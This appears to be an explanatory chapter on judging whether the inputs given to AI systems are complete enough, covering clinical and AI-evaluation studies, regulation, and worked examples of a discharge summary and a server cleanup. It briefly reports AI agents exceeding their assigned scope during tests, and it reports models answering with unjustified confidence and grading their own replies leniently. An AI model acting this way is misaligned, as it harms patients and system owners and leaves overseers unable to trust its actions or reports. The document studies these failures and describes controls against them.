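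A doctor doesn't need every fact, only those that could change the decision. Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *When to Stop Asking*, make this exact with clinical scores. One of these, CHADS₂, estimates the risk of stroke for people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of at least 75, and two points for a past stroke or mini-stroke. A total of two or more means high risk. If some items are unknown, the available facts still settle the question when

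lowest possible score ≥ 2, or highest possible score < 2

A patient of 80 with heart failure already has two points, so the other items can't change the decision. Another patient's description lists high blood pressure, no heart failure and no diabetes, but omits age and stroke history, so the score could be anywhere from 1 to 4. Only the first description is complete for this decision, although it states two facts and the second states three.

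Watanabe and colleagues showed five models pairs of such cases and asked which one the facts already settled. They then added a relevant fact to the unsettled case that still left it unsettled, and every model became more likely to pick that case. With its reasoning set to high, Claude Opus 4.5 was wrong on 12.5 per cent of pairs before the addition and 23.3 per cent after it. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting went from two errors in 120 pairs to six, which could be chance. Irrelevant text didn't have this effect, and when the models ran without reasoning, it made them less likely to pick the longer case. Relevant details in a patient's history can therefore mislead a model into judging an incomplete history complete.

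### Whether models ask for the missing facts

Physicians wrote the criteria for marking replies in HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations. The criteria include factual accuracy and whether the model recognises that it needs more context. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians compared replies from several models with replies that other physicians had written with unlimited time and internet access. GPT-5.5 Instant failed to ask for necessary context less often than older models and the physicians who wrote replies.

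*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested how models handle missing information by deleting the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations. A good reply would point out the gap, ask about it or express suitable uncertainty. Four models marked the replies. When marks from a model's own company's judge were excluded, Claude Opus 4.8 answered with unjustified confidence 8 per cent of the time, Grok 4.3 21 per cent, GPT-5.5 30 per cent and Gemini 3.5 Flash 33 per cent. When GPT-5.5 marked its own replies, its rate was only 14 per cent.

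Even the other companies' judges may have been too lenient. On a sample of 50 replies, the four judges accepted between 66 and 84 per cent as suitably cautious, while two independent clinicians accepted 52 and 70 per cent. The deletions were crude, though. Of the 33 shortened messages behind that sample, 24 broke off mid-word, an obvious sign that something is missing, and 14 were still answerable. The study is also small, and its percentages are better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

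Models also disagree about what to do with the same incomplete case. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra on 50 synthetic patients, showing them a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the recorded evidence for each. The models had to make a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or pass the case to a clinician, and they disagreed on 137 of the 200 versions. Qwen asked for another fact half of the time even when it had all the evidence, so a model's question doesn't prove that the notes are incomplete. Gemini made a diagnosis in 92 per cent of cases with three-quarters of the evidence. Qwen was somewhat more willing to diagnose after receiving a fact it had chosen than after receiving a randomly chosen one, but the difference was statistically uncertain and its diagnoses were not reliably more accurate.

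### The same patient in other words

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues' *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) changes how clinical cases are described while keeping the clinically relevant facts the same. The researchers swapped or removed the patient's gender where it shouldn't matter, or rewrote the text in a more colourful or more anxious tone. Five models gave 226,191 responses to 6,232 versions of the cases, deciding whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed a visit, and whether they needed a test or referral. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of three physicians on the original version.

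GPT-4o was right on 91.7 per cent of the original cases, slightly more than the 90.5 per cent for individual physicians. Rewriting the cases in a colourful tone lowered accuracy by 10.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 15.9 for Qwen2.5-32B. The models also recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and rewriting the text often made this more common.

A change of tone might alter the medical picture, since an anxious description can suggest worse symptoms. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority advice stayed the same. Averaged over the four kinds of change, accuracy fell by 14.2 points for DeepSeek-R1-32B, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B, 3.6 for GPT-4o, 3.5 for Llama 3.3 70B and 1.3 for MedGemma-27B. MedGemma's accuracy fell the least but was also the lowest to begin with. All five are older models, and current ones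 may be less sensitive to such changes.

Training on medical text doesn't reliably make models more consistent when questions are reworded. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, compared general and medical versions of small open models (up to 8 billion parameters) on reworded exam questions. Some medical models were among the most consistent, but others were less consistent than their general counterparts. The team also discarded 239 of 2,000 rewordings that failed checks for unchanged clinical meaning, although the model that wrote them had been instructed to preserve every fact.

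*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) concludes that changes in sentence structure lowered accuracy from 98–99 per cent to 94–95 per cent. This conclusion needs caution because those figures match the paper's rates of valid responses, and a valid response can still be medically wrong.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act, US medical device rules and US bank guidance all include duties or advice about a system's inputs, but none of them allows good inputs to replace evidence about its outputs.

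| Rules | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Instructions for use describe the input data where appropriate; organisations that control the data keep it relevant and representative | Suppliers test and declare accuracy; people can override results; suppliers and users monitor the system |
| US medical device rules | Design requirements must be complete, unambiguous and free of conflicts | Manufacturers verify the design and validate the product for its intended use |
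| US bank guidance | Banks assess data quality and assumptions | Banks compare results with real outcomes and keep monitoring them |

The AI Act's high-risk uses include scoring people's creditworthiness and sorting emergency patients by urgency. An amendment has postponed the duties for listed uses like these to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws to 2 August 2028.

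Article 26 of the Act makes the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, responsible for input data. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, which is a weaker standard than completeness. A person who uses a system privately isn't a deployer under the Act, so a patient typing symptoms at home has no such duty. Articles 14 and 15 require effective human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy however good the inputs are. They don't generally require a person to approve each result, but for some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with certain exceptions.

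US medical device rules come closest to demanding a complete specification. Since February 2026, the Food and Drug Administration's quality regulation has incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, which says design requirements must be complete and unambiguous. Even after reviewing those requirements thoroughly, manufacturers must verify that the design meets them and separately validate that the product suits its intended use. In the terms used earlier, verification checks whether the product's behaviour lies in S, and validation checks whether it lies in A.

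US law also exempts from medical device regulation some software that advises health professionals. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, and so doesn't have to rely primarily on the software. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients, who are poor at checking its recommendations, as the Oxford trial found.

In 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* for banks, replacing guidance from 2011. The revised guidance treats poor input data as one source of risk and recommends validating a model before its first use. It warns that material risk can remain even after rigorous validation, so banks should compare the model's results with what later happens and supplement them with other information.

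This guidance isn't enforceable, and it excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. A bank that uses a language model has to decide which controls are appropriate under its general risk management. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's notice on the guidance, announced that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of such systems.

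### Four questions about a use

Whether it is safe to skip a check depends on how much time or money the check takes, whether the action can be undone, how often similar cases recur and who would be harmed by a mistake. The table gives typical answers for five uses.

| Use | Cheap to check? | Reversible? | Many similar cases? | Who bears an error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting support emails | Yes | Yes | Yes | Customers, slightly |
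| Health advice to the public | Not for the patient | Not if treatment comes too late | Many, but varied | The patient |
| Drafting a discharge summary | Fairly, for the treating doctor | Until someone acts on it | Yes | The patient |
| Scoring a loan application | Not when the bank decides | Partly | Yes | The applicant and the bank |
| Changing a live server | Often, before the change | Only with preparation | Few | The company and its customers |

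Only the emails have a reassuring entry in every column. Health advice has a bad entry in most columns, and its large number of users doesn't make up for this, because a sample of ordinary cases may contain few emergencies.

A bank can't tell on the day whether one applicant will repay, but it can check its loan scores in bulk by comparing thousands of them with later repayments. This comparison misses wrongful refusals, because those applicants never get a loan to repay. The bank has to look for those errors another way, for example by having staff review a sample of refusals.

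The last column affects the earlier rule for weighing the cost of a check against the expected loss. Suppose 1 per cent of a hospital's letters contain a serious error, and checking a letter costs $5. If an error costs the hospital $100 in extra work, the expected loss per letter is $1, and the hospital saves money by skipping the check. If the same error also does $10,000 of harm to the patient, the expected loss to everyone is $101. An organisation that counts only its own losses will check too little whenever someone else bears most of the harm.

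### A drafted discharge summary

When a patient leaves hospital, the hospital sends a discharge summary to the family doctor. Suppose a model drafts it from the patient's record. The hospital can specify the headings, the length, the reader and the parts of the record to use. It can also require a reason for every change to the patient's medicines, or "not recorded" where the record has none. These instructions prevent many bad drafts and make the rest easier to check, because the doctor always finds the medicines in the same place.

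No one can tell from the specification whether the patient's record is correct. Suppose a consultant stopped a blood thinner and nobody entered the change. A draft that follows every instruction then tells the family doctor to keep prescribing the drug. A program that checks the draft against the hospital's prescribing system won't catch the mistake, because both contain it. The people most likely to notice it are the consultant, a colleague who was present and the patient.

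A doctor who treated the patient should therefore check the draft before the hospital sends it. Reading only the draft may reveal a strange dose but not a missing test result. To find omissions, the doctor has to start from the record and from memory, then look in the draft for each item that matters: changed medicines, allergies, results still to come and follow-up appointments. A program can make this comparison for items the hospital records reliably.

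The hospital writes many discharge summaries, so it can also measure how often the drafts are wrong. If 300 drafts contain no serious errors, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 1% on the serious error rate. In a hospital with 50 discharges a day, the true rate could still be as high as one seriously wrong summary every two days. Such a sample might justify dropping a second doctor's review, but it would hardly justify dropping the first doctor's.

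### A change to a live server

A programmer might ask an agent to free space on a live server by deleting log files more than 30 days old. The programmer can specify the server, the folder, the age limit and any files to keep, and can tell the agent to stop if it finds anything unexpected. But Ji and colleagues found in tests that agents sometimes go beyond the necessary scope even when the target is named precisely.

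The request also can't include facts that the programmer doesn't know. For example, the accounts team may still use last quarter's logs, or the folder may be a link to storage that other servers share.

Unlike a draft letter, a command takes effect at once, so a check afterwards may come too late, as it would have in the PocketOS case. The company has to create the pause that the hospital already has. It can have the agent only list the files to delete, using an account that has no permission to delete anything. A simple program then confirms that every file on the list is old enough and actually stored in the right folder, and the programmer looks through the list for anything unexpected. Once the programmer approves the list, another simple program deletes exactly those files, so the agent has no opportunity to depart from the plan.

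The programmer may still approve deleting logs that the accounts team needs. The company can make that mistake reversible by moving the files to cheaper storage instead of deleting them, which frees the same space on the server. Afterwards, it should check that the space is free and that the services still respond. Those checks won't show that the accounts team needs the logs, and the problem will surface only when somebody next looks for them. If the team uses the logs once a quarter, the company has to keep the files for more than three months.
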